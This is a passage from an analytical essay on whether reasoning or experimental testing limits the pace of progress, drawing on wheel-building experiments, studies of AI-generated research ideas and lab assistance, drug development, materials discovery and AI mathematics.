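In another 14 chains, students also passed on a short written theory, but their wheels improved at about the same rate. Only 6 of the 56 inherited theories covered both principles. Students who inherited a theory about one principle tried a narrower range of wheels, and understood that principle better and the other one worse. The preference for pure catalysts narrowed Haber and Mittasch's search in much the same way.

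So people can improve a device a good deal by trying things and keeping what works, as in McNerney and colleagues' model of learning curves. But the inventors in that model choose at random, and the students didn't. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes Olivier Morin, a researcher outside the team, who noticed that the students avoided arrangements that were bad on both counts. Even with crude intuition, they ruled out many poor candidates before testing them.

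The experiment also can't show how much a good theory helps, because hardly anyone had one. The six students who inherited a complete theory did build compact, lopsided wheels. Someone who knew the physics could presumably have built a fast wheel within a few attempts, without needing most of the other twenty.

### Did understanding really stay flat?

François Osiurak's team in Lyon suspected that the test had failed to detect what the students learned. One of the three permitted answers was "no difference", and it was always wrong. The team explains in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that students may have expected each answer to be right about equally often. A student who therefore chose "no difference" a third of the time could have scored at most about 6.7 out of ten, however well they understood the wheel.

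The Lyon team repeated the experiment with two 24-question tests that left out this answer, and added a control group who never used the wheel. *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) found that this time understanding rose along with speed. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues) reports that both rose again when the team passed only partial or degraded information between participants.

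The two teams agree that the wheels got faster, and they may disagree about understanding because they used different tests. A third version, run in Gothenburg with 90 participants, complicates that explanation. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) also dropped the "no difference" answer, yet test scores rose only slightly and had no relation to wheel speed. The quality of participants' written theories did improve over the first four positions in the chain, and better theories went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measures the wrong skill, since participants practise building wheels and then have to compare pictures of them.

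Their own measure has a weakness too. Everyone after the first participant had read the previous person's theory, so the theories could have improved through copying and small corrections without anyone understanding the wheel much better.

Even a real rise in understanding wouldn't show that understanding made the wheels faster. Later participants had seen more results and would have learned something from them, whether or not they used it. The chains that passed on theories come closer to showing whether understanding causes improvement. The theories made little difference there, but most of them were poor. Derex and his colleagues claimed only that a technology can improve without a matching rise in what each person understands, not that reasoning plays no part. I think the Lille result supports that narrower claim, though a close look at the test weakens the support.

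The number of attempts may matter more than the chain. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) later compared experimental designs in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, and found that people who repeatedly worked on a task alone did better than those in any other condition.

### One attempt with a ball and a cup

An attempt with the wheel takes half a minute, so participants have little reason to think for an hour first. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who do theoretical research on AI safety, have described a workshop in which each participant gets only one attempt. A metal ball rolls down a toy-car ramp and off the edge of a table, and the participant must say where to put a cup on the floor to catch it. Participants can test parts of the process beforehand but can't run the whole thing.

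It looks like a school physics problem. If the ball drops a height h on the ramp, leaves it horizontally and then falls a height H to the floor, it lands at a distance

d = 2 × √(f × h × H)

where f is the share of the ball's energy that goes into moving forward. For a ball that slides without friction, f is 1. A solid ball that rolls puts two sevenths of its energy into spinning, so f is 5/7. With a 30-centimetre ramp and a 75-centimetre table, the answers are 95 and 80 centimetres. A participant who forgets the spin will put the cup 15 centimetres too far away. One who remembers it can still miss, because the track may bend or rub. If that costs the ball a tenth of its speed, it lands 8 centimetres short, which is about the width of a cup.

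Wentworth says the great majority of participants fail. He thinks the few who succeed do so because they check parts of the real equipment instead of trusting an idealised calculation, not just because they are lucky. For instance, a participant could measure the ball's speed at the bottom of the ramp. That measurement includes the effects of spin, friction, bending and anything else that slows the ball on the ramp, even if the participant hasn't thought of it. The participant then only has to calculate the fall, and the physics of a short fall is simple.

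If he is right, the better reasoners succeed by choosing a better partial test, as the Wright brothers did with their wind tunnel. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's account doubted that even thorough testing would be enough, arguing that someone who perfected the ramp and cup in a laboratory would still have at least a 10% chance of missing after moving them to another room for the demonstration. Wentworth agreed, but said that a careful person would retest parts of the equipment in the new room. NASA's engineers learned the need for such retesting from the Saturn V's fuel line.

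The workshop is weak evidence because it was small and informal and had no control group. Luck is also hard to rule out. If people's guesses were spread evenly over 40 centimetres around the right spot, one in five would land in an 8-centimetre cup. Retesting the successful participants on a new ramp would separate skill from luck. Since a miss had no consequences, some of those who failed might have checked much more if they had been launching a spacecraft.

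### Research ideas before and after testing

Participants in the workshop could start from a formula, but researchers usually have none for predicting how well a new idea will work, so they rely on judgement. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how well expert judgements of ideas hold up after someone carries out the ideas.

They took ideas for new ways of prompting language models from an earlier study. Some came from human researchers and some from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model released in 2024. Expert reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea had rated the AI system's ideas higher.

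Si and colleagues then randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 experienced researchers. The researchers could change details of the experiments, such as the data, but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
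|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI system's ideas lost one to two points on every measure, while the human ideas lost much less, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores than the human ideas on all four measures, but with only 43 projects, this could be chance. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas looked better than they were, but only weak evidence that they were worse than the human ideas.

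Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an idea deserved publication if the results showed a significant improvement. After the experiments, reviewers could see whether the method worked, and they noticed other problems, such as missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy use of computing power. The AI system had also proposed some expensive studies with human raters. The researchers replaced the raters with automatic scoring in six projects, but excluding those projects didn't change the result.

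The way the AI system picked its ideas may have widened the gap. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Suppose half the variation in how good an idea looks comes from its real quality and half from error. A winning idea will then, on average, be only half as far above average as it looks. A person who contributes a single idea hasn't picked it from thousands by how good it looked.

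Scores before and after testing were only weakly correlated for most measures, and the AI system's ideas that were rated more exciting before testing tended to be rated less exciting afterward. The experts' early ratings had low predictive validity, to use a term from drug testing, so choosing ideas by them would have been little better than choosing at random.

Testing every idea isn't feasible, because at 103 hours each, 4,000 ideas would take one full-time researcher about 200 years. Idea generation wasn't the bottleneck here, because coming up with ideas took far less effort than finding out which ones worked. Better judgement would still have helped by leaving fewer ideas to test.

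The ban on changing the central method makes the comparison fair, but in normal research people revise an idea when the first results are disappointing. The researchers working on AI ideas also spent fewer hours on them, 94 compared with 113 for human ideas, although reviewers rated their code equally good. Ideas for prompts may also not be typical of ideas for engines or medicines.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with a newer model. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the range of language models' ideas with the range in published papers, but doesn't measure how well the ideas work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, so its low scores are weak evidence about current models. Its successors can run some experiments and revise their ideas based on the results, which the system in the original study couldn't do.

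### AI advice for beginners in a laboratory

A good plan can also fail because the person carrying it out lacks practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI advice helps such people. The study randomly assigned 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants worked independently in a fully equipped biology laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with safety training but no instruction in the procedures.

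The main measure was whether a participant completed a set sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference isn't statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

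Some secondary results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

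Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any other resource, including any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that tacit knowledge, such as how to keep equipment sterile or judge by eye whether cells are healthy, is easier to pick up from a demonstration than from text. This fits Wang's point that a chip maker can't get skill from written instructions.

But tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Growing cells depends heavily on it, and beginners in both groups did better at that than Hong and colleagues had expected. In another task, which depended more on written information, the models often gave wrong answers that a beginner would struggle to notice. Better models could correct those errors even if beginners' manual skills stayed the same. An experienced biologist might also have got more from the same models by asking better questions and ignoring bad advice.

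The trial comes close to the doubling test for a bottleneck, because everyone had the same laboratory, materials and hours but different advice. Its result applies to beginners using mid-2025 models, and even for them the range is too wide to rule out advice as the bottleneck.

### From small tasks to whole technologies

Si's and Hong's teams assigned ideas and advisers at random, so they could measure the effect of each. Historians of ammonia or the atomic bomb can't do this. But such experiments are practical only for tasks that many people can finish in minutes to a few months, and BASF took about four years to turn Haber's demonstration into a factory. A 20-minute experiment also can't show the benefit of a theory that takes a year to develop and then guides ten years of work, so the time spent on the theory would look wasted.

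Small tasks also have fewer parts that affect one another. Increasing the number of weights on the wheel from four to eight would raise the number of possible arrangements from about 20,000 to 430 million. Trial and error would cover a much smaller share of them, so a good theory would save more work. But a good theory would also be harder to find, and a theory that covered only one of many principles could mislead people more.

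Högberg and colleagues add that an experiment can't test for invention if it leaves participants no room to invent. Participants chose the weights' positions on a computer and couldn't add a spoke or change the axle. They never handled the wheel, and many of those in Gothenburg didn't at first notice that a real wheel stood in front of them.

The axle may have mattered more than anything the students could change. The Lyon team copied the Lille wheel but used a steel axle instead of a wooden one. Högberg and colleagues give the maximum speed as 230 metres an hour for the Lyon wheel and 154 for the Lille one. If the axle accounts for the difference, replacing it raised the top speed by about half, while a chain of students in Lille had raised the average speed by 18%.

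None of these experiments tested resource acquisition either, because the organisers supplied the equipment. Hong's participants had to pick the right materials from a list, but they didn't have to buy them or find money for a laboratory.

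## Design and testing of medicines and materials

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days, then took eleven months to test it and get permission to use it. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. By 13 January Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the molecule for the vaccine, and they never changed it.

| Date | Step | Days since the sequence |
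|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2020 | Final design | 2 |
| 7 February | First batch for human trials | 27 |
| 16 March | First volunteer injected | 65 |
| 27 July | Start of the large final trial | 198 |
| 16 November | First results from that trial | 310 |
| 18 December | Emergency authorisation in the United States | 342 |

An instant design would have brought the authorisation forward to day 340.

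The design also took more work than the two days suggest. The vaccine contains messenger RNA that cells use to make the virus's spike protein, which the immune system then learns to recognise. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had reported in 2005 how to alter messenger RNA so that it provokes less inflammation. Scientists working on MERS, a related virus, had found two small changes that keep the spike in the right shape. The designers could reuse both solutions in January 2020.

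Money shortened the testing of Moderna's vaccine. Firms normally wait for the results of one stage before preparing for the next, because most candidates fail. The US government promised Moderna up to $955 million for development and about $1.5 billion for the first 100 million doses, so the company could prepare for each stage and for mass production without waiting.

The spread of the virus also sped up testing. The final trial had about 30,000 participants, half of whom received a placebo. Its main analysis counted 196 people with COVID-19, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, which gives an efficacy of 94%. Only about 1.3% of the placebo group had fallen ill. If the virus had been ten times rarer, the same trial would have needed about ten times as long to collect as many cases.

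Some of the time was much harder to remove. Participants received two doses 28 days apart, and the researchers counted illnesses only from 14 days after the second. The regulator also wanted at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half of the participants. Several scientists proposed infecting vaccinated volunteers on purpose, which might have saved some of this time and takes dozens of people instead of thousands. But such a trial can't reveal rare side effects, and young, healthy volunteers may not respond as older people do.

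It is also unusual for the first design to work. Researchers have been testing HIV vaccines in people since 1987, and none has worked well enough for regulators to approve it. A better idea would help far more with HIV than it would have with COVID-19, but researchers would still need a trial to know it was better.

### Fewer drugs for the same money

Drug research as a whole became much less productive in the second half of the twentieth century. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the inflation-adjusted cost of research per approved drug roughly doubled every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a nearly hundredfold increase. People in the industry call this trend Eroom's Law. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

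Over the same period, the individual steps became much faster. In the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. If the number of candidates had been the bottleneck, drugs should have become cheaper.

Scannell and Bosley argue that drugs have become harder to discover because the tests got worse. When a laboratory test predicts well what a drug will do in patients, researchers use it to find good drugs, then move on because the disease has a treatment. Tests for drugs that lower blood pressure predict well, for example, and doctors now have many cheap blood pressure drugs. Alzheimer's researchers still have to rely on tests in mice, which have repeatedly given misleading results. Another common explanation is that researchers found the easy drugs first. Scannell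 and Bosley object that this risks being circular, because people judge how easy a drug was to find by what it cost to find. They add that good old drugs make new ones less valuable without making them harder to discover.

Scannell and Bosley measure a test's predictive validity by a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the test is useless and 1 if it ranks candidates perfectly. Their model treats both the test score and the true quality as bell curves. If a compound scores y standard deviations above average in the test, then in patients it will on average be only

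expected quality = ρ × y

standard deviations above average, with a spread of √(1 − ρ²) around that.

Suppose a compound must be among the best 1% to succeed as a drug, or at least 2.3 standard deviations above average in quality. A laboratory tests 1,000 compounds and takes the top scorer into trials. As in the earlier search model, that compound's test score is about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between test scores and quality is 0.4, the compound's expected quality is only 1.3 standard deviations above average, and it has about a 13% chance of reaching 2.3. The table gives that chance for other cases.

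| Correlation | 1,000 compounds | 10,000 compounds | 100,000 compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 13% | 20% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 32% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 32% | 49% | 65% |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps slightly more than testing ten times as many compounds, and raising it to 0.6 helps more than testing a hundred times as many. With a correlation of 0.1, even a hundredfold increase in testing does almost no good. Scannell and Bosley find the same pattern over much of the range they examine, so even a small decline in test quality could have cancelled the enormous gains in speed.

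Several mediocre tests don't easily replace a good one. In one example, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate per 14 compounds screened, while three successive tests with correlations of 0.6 find one per 70. Adding a second test can even make the selection worse if it mostly agrees with the first and correlates poorly with results in patients.

This explanation of Eroom's Law is still a hypothesis, because nobody tracked the validity of the industry's tests over sixty years. Evidence from individual diseases gives it some support. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* reports that researchers have found no evidence that results in animals carry over to patients for stroke, despite massive investment. The decline also seems to have stopped around 2010. Michael Ringel and colleagues, who reported this in 2020, gave much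 of the credit to better information about which drugs to pursue, including evidence from human genetics.

### Better tests

If Scannell and Bosley are right, a much better reasoner would help more by improving the tests than by suggesting more compounds. But it would be hard to tell whether a test had improved. To distinguish a correlation of 0.4 from one of 0.5 with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about 270 compounds that had gone through both the cheap test and a trial in patients, and few diseases have that many. Companies also take only the top scorers into trials, so they rarely learn how the rejected compounds would have done.

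People may be under-using records of past trials. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans* describes a Stanford project, published in September 2026, in which AI agents catalogued about 50,000 clinical trials in less than a week. They found that drugs were 48% more likely to reach the market and had 32% fewer reported side effects if the gene they acted on was active mainly in one type of cell and tended to be either on or off rather than partly active. A company could check both properties before making any molecules.

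The pattern comes from drugs that companies had already chosen, so it may not hold for new ones. The Stanford team also counts one of the agents' proposals as a success, but the agents could have found the idea in the literature. Using only information from before January 2025, the agents proposed attaching a toxic drug to an antibody against a protein called B7-H3, and in August 2025 US regulators gave special status to a drug of this kind. Companies had been giving such drugs to cancer patients for years by then.

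Other firms simulate the trial itself. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that in July 2026 the start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several large trials, before the results were known, and has been right about five of six. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 11% of the time. The forecasts are still interesting, because a simulation takes a month or less and only around 12% of candidates that enter trials reach approval. A method that reliably spotted half the failures would save the industry much of the $140 billion it spends each year on clinical testing.

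The chemist Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize for computer models of molecules, is doubtful. He said that scientists have good models of atoms, electrons and proteins but not of patients, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). Missing data, which limited Lee's simulated rocket, is a much larger problem when simulating a human body.

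### Drugs designed with AI

AI has shortened the first part of drug development. *AI Meets IPF*, an article by researchers at Insilico Medicine, reports that the company now takes 13 months on average to get from the start of a project to a molecule fit for clinical development, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. The company chose both the projects and the comparison, so the size of the gain is uncertain. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* recounts that critics faulted an earlier demonstration, in which software designed inhibitors of the protein DDR1, for not counting the time spent developing the model.

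Insilico's most advanced drug, rentosertib, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that kills many patients within a few years. The company's software picked out a protein, TNIK, as a cause of the scarring, then proposed molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* puts the time from choosing the protein to choosing the molecule at roughly 18 months. A phase I trial then tested the drug, mainly for safety, in 78 healthy people.

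Phase II trials are the first real test of whether a drug works in patients. In rentosertib's phase II trial, published in 2025, 71 patients in China received one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The researchers measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs. AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that patients on 60 milligrams a day gained an average of 98 millilitres (95% confidence interval 11 to 186), while the placebo group lost an average of 20 millilitres (95% confidence interval from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76).

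These numbers are encouraging but don't establish that the drug works. The two groups differed by about 119 millilitres, with a 95% range of −11 to 248 based on a rough calculation from the published ranges. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, and chance could explain the difference, though only barely. Measures of patients' quality of life were largely inconclusive.

A phase III trial should settle the matter. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September 2026, and the trial's lead investigator expected approval three to four years after it began if all goes well. According to City News Service, 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites will take the drug or a placebo for a year each, and the trial should run until the end of 2029. The trial should therefore take about twice as long as the whole search for the protein and the molecule.

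Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that blocks a protein called TYK2, is further ahead. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two phase III trials, 61% and 52% of patients saw their skin improve by at least 90%, compared with about 5% on a placebo. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that in a later trial, the pill completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over two and a half times the rate for Sotyktu, an approved drug that blocks the same protein. Takeda, which bought the drug for $4 billion, expects the US regulator to decide whether to approve it in the first quarter of 2027.

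It is less clear how much AI contributed to this. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes that Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, used physics-based simulation along with machine learning, and that there is no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-discovered. By the tracker's count, no AI-discovered drug had full US approval as of October 2026.

Other researchers had already shown that blocking TYK2, as zasocitinib does, helps people with psoriasis, so the drug is good evidence that computation can help chemists design a better molecule for a known purpose. Rentosertib, by contrast, depends on a new claim about what causes a disease, and most drugs fail because such claims turn out to be wrong.

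Success rates show the same split. *Redefining drug discovery* cites a 2024 analysis in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules (88%) that had completed phase I by the end of 2023 were successful, compared with 40–65% for the industry. In phase II the rate was about 40%, which is ordinary. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection by Andreas Bender and others that most of the AI programmes used well-known biology and chemistry, which made safety problems less likely. Well-known biology should also help in phase II, so the ordinary result there looks a little disappointing.

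If the improvement in phase I were real and nothing else changed, the share of molecules entering trials that reach the market would rise by about two thirds. But phase I is the cheapest stage, and some molecules that would once have failed there may fail later instead.

Those figures are now nearly three years old. PYMNTS's more recent *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of drugs from AI-focused companies advanced from phase II, compared with 29% across the industry, but warns that the data are limited. If the figure came from 20 drugs, companies with no advantage would do that well about one time in eleven. Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate in trials, because too few have finished the late stages. His caution deserves weight because he would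 gain from claiming otherwise. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, take a similar view.

Some AI drug projects have also failed. Sumitomo Pharma and Exscientia dropped DSP-1181, one of the first AI-designed molecules in human trials, despite its good safety record in phase I, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited benefit and that BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug failed.

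Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares phase II trials to a slow toll booth with seven lanes of traffic leading into it, where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than an old Toyota. The comparison is right about speed but leaves out selection. If AI systems got better at predicting which drugs will fail, fewer drugs would join the queue for phase II.

More drug candidates would lengthen the queue for clinical trials, since trials need volunteers. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that trials already run late or stop early because they can't recruit enough patients. Treatments tailored to small groups of patients would make recruitment even harder.

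### Materials predicted and materials made

In materials science, the gap between candidates and tests is even wider. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of these, or about one in 500. Hardly anyone had tried to make the rest, so the low share doesn't mean those predictions were wrong.

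The same week, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, in which robots mix powders, heat them and X-ray the product while software selects what to try next. In 17 days the lab tried to make 58 computationally predicted compounds, and the team reported that 41 of the attempts succeeded.

The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the software had often matched a compound to an X-ray pattern that it fitted badly, and had failed to account for disorder. The predictions put each kind of metal atom in its own fixed place, but in real crystals similar metals often swap places at random. The critics thought the robots had probably made a disordered compound that was already known in about two thirds of the claimed successes. Gerbrand Ceder,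 who led the Berkeley team, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better but maintained that the laboratory had achieved its aim of showing that a machine could plan and carry out syntheses.

The critics reached their conclusion without new samples, by reasoning better about measurements the A-Lab had already taken. In this case, the robots had produced data faster than it was correctly interpreted. Microsoft's MatterGen, a later system that proposes materials with a chosen property, faced a similar criticism. In January 2025 its developers reported making one of its crystals and finding its stiffness within 20% of the target, but the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the crystal was a disordered compound known since the 1970s.

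Predicted stability is also only an imperfect guide to whether a material will work in practice. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the usual calculation takes hours and gives only an approximate indication of stability, while trying to make the material can take months. They give the example of solid electrolytes for batteries. A good one must conduct ions well, survive contact with the rest of the battery and be practical to manufacture, and no single calculation covers all three.

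At the A-Lab's pace of 58 attempts in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 300 years to try all 380,000 of GNoME's promising crystals. If a person or AI could pick the thousand most useful ones, the work would take ten months.

Such a reasoner might lack the right data, because chemists rarely publish failures. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which researchers trained a program on unpublished records of failed reactions from old notebooks. The program then did better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. This is another example of under-used data, though somebody had to run the failed reactions first.

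Using more AI systems won't necessarily produce more varied ideas either. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses and found that the answers clustered around similar ideas.

### How researchers speed up a slow step

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA, shows that a slow step can speed up. The project began in 1990 and cost about $3 billion. It took nine years to read the first billion letters, a milestone it reached in November 1999, and about four months to read the second billion.

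The leaders of the Human Genome Project spent much of their early money on maps and cheaper methods, because reading the whole genome with the machines of 1990 would have been far too expensive. From 1998, new machines ran the DNA through hair-thin tubes and needed far less work by hand. A private rival, Celera, cut the genome into random fragments, read them all and used computers to reassemble them from their overlaps. Computation replaced much of the laboratory mapping, although Celera also used the public project's data. The cost of reading one person's genome has fallen from about $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000.

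Sequencing was easy to speed up in one respect, because fragments can be read in parallel and twice as many machines can read twice as many in the same time. A trial of a year-long treatment takes at least a year, however many patients enroll. Cheap sequencing also did not by itself make drugs cheap to develop, as shown by Eroom's Law, the observation that drug development has become more expensive over time.

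Automated laboratories are an attempt to speed up other experiments as the new machines sped up sequencing. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University reported a system that continuously changes a chemical mixture as it flows through a tube and measures it along the way, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. It collected at least ten times as much data as earlier systems in the same time.

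In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, a language model, had designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots to make a protein without living cells. The robots tried more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of the protein by 40%. BASF, by comparison, took years to run its 20,000 catalyst tests. However, each protein reaction took only hours and used a tiny volume of liquid, and the protein was a standard one that glows, so a machine can measure it at once. Researchers deliberately choose such problems for automation, and most problems in medicine aren't like them.

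In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman discusses Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from designing a drug with AI to having experimental data within 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI, and most of the others make and test the compounds. To get data that quickly, the company built its own animal facility, got approval for its procedures in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

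Blekhman argues that searching the literature and forming hypotheses were never the bottleneck in most biomedical research. If these tasks take 5% of a project's time, doing them a hundred times as fast saves less than 5%. Winning a grant takes 12 to 18 months, and recruiting patients or breeding mice with the right genes can take longer. The 5% figure is only illustrative, and Blekhman does not account for the failed projects that a better hypothesis could prevent.

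Many of the delays on Blekhman's list also come from institutions, and people could choose to shorten them, as Moderna's funders showed. Others, such as waiting for mice to age, are biological and limit how much of Amodei's forecast for biology can come true.

### Many hypotheses and few tests

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an article based on interviews with ten of its own researchers and engineers, describes validation, or checking whether an idea is true, as the new bottleneck in science. It argues that AI agents have made hypotheses plentiful and easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive outside mathematics and computing. Most scientists already had more ideas than they could pursue, and many struggle to get time in the facilities they need.

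Google DeepMind builds the agents, so it has no obvious reason to understate what they can do alone. It does have a reason to want more laboratories, because they would make its agents more useful. It has set up its own laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London and recommends that governments fund others. It also says that automated laboratories suit only some fields, are expensive and are at an early stage.

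Gary Peltz, a Stanford scientist, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two, and an AI agent called Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, two of the agent's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. With so few drugs, this could easily be luck. If exactly two of the five worked, both would be among the agent's three picks 30% of the time by chance. Tests on cells are also cheap, and it is unknown how well they predict whether a drug will help patients.

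In the other case, José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked Co-Scientist how a family of bacterial genes spreads between species. His team had worked on the question for most of a decade and had found, but not yet published, that the genes use tails from different viruses. After two days, Co-Scientist produced five explanations and ranked that one first.

New Scientist reported in 2025 that Co-Scientist had been given an earlier paper by the team describing how these genes take viral tails, so it did not do ten years' work in two days. The remaining step was not obvious, since the team had missed it for years. But Co-Scientist's five explanations still had to be tested before any could count as a discovery, and Penadés could recognise the right one at once only because his laboratory had already done the experiments.

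A dispute in September 2026 raised the same question about credit. Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

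Both statements can be true. Claude may have drawn a conclusion that the group had not, using data Claude could not have produced itself. How much credit its reasoning deserves depends on how soon the group would have reached that conclusion without it, which nobody can now find out. A fairer trial would give the same unpublished data to a model and to several experts who hadn't seen it, then test all their answers in the laboratory.

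A reader of Blekhman's essay suggested a similar check on how well AI systems choose. If agents propose far more candidates than laboratories can test, their rankings will increasingly determine which ideas are tried. Laboratories could check those rankings with two or three extra tests each time, using low-ranked candidates alongside the favourites. If the low-ranked ones succeeded just as often, the ranking would not be predicting success.

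## AI systems in mathematics, software and AI research

Laboratories can't test most of the drugs and materials that AI systems propose. In mathematics and software, a computer can often do the testing by checking a proof or running a program. AI research lies in between, because its experiments also run on computers, but the largest ones use thousands of expensive chips for months.

AI companies have added a large amount of machine reasoning to mathematics, software and AI research in the past few years. If reasoning had been the only bottleneck, all three fields should have sped up by similar amounts. If testing was also a bottleneck, mathematics should have gained the most, because it depends least on tests.

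This is only a partial natural experiment, because AI systems don't reason equally well in every field. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that recent models got better at mathematics and coding by attempting problems and learning from which attempts succeeded. That works best where a computer can check answers quickly, so models also tend to be most capable in the fields where tests are quick.

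### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of new mathematics written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model made progress on about one in eleven. The average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

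Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For the rest, somebody has to read the manuscript. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts.

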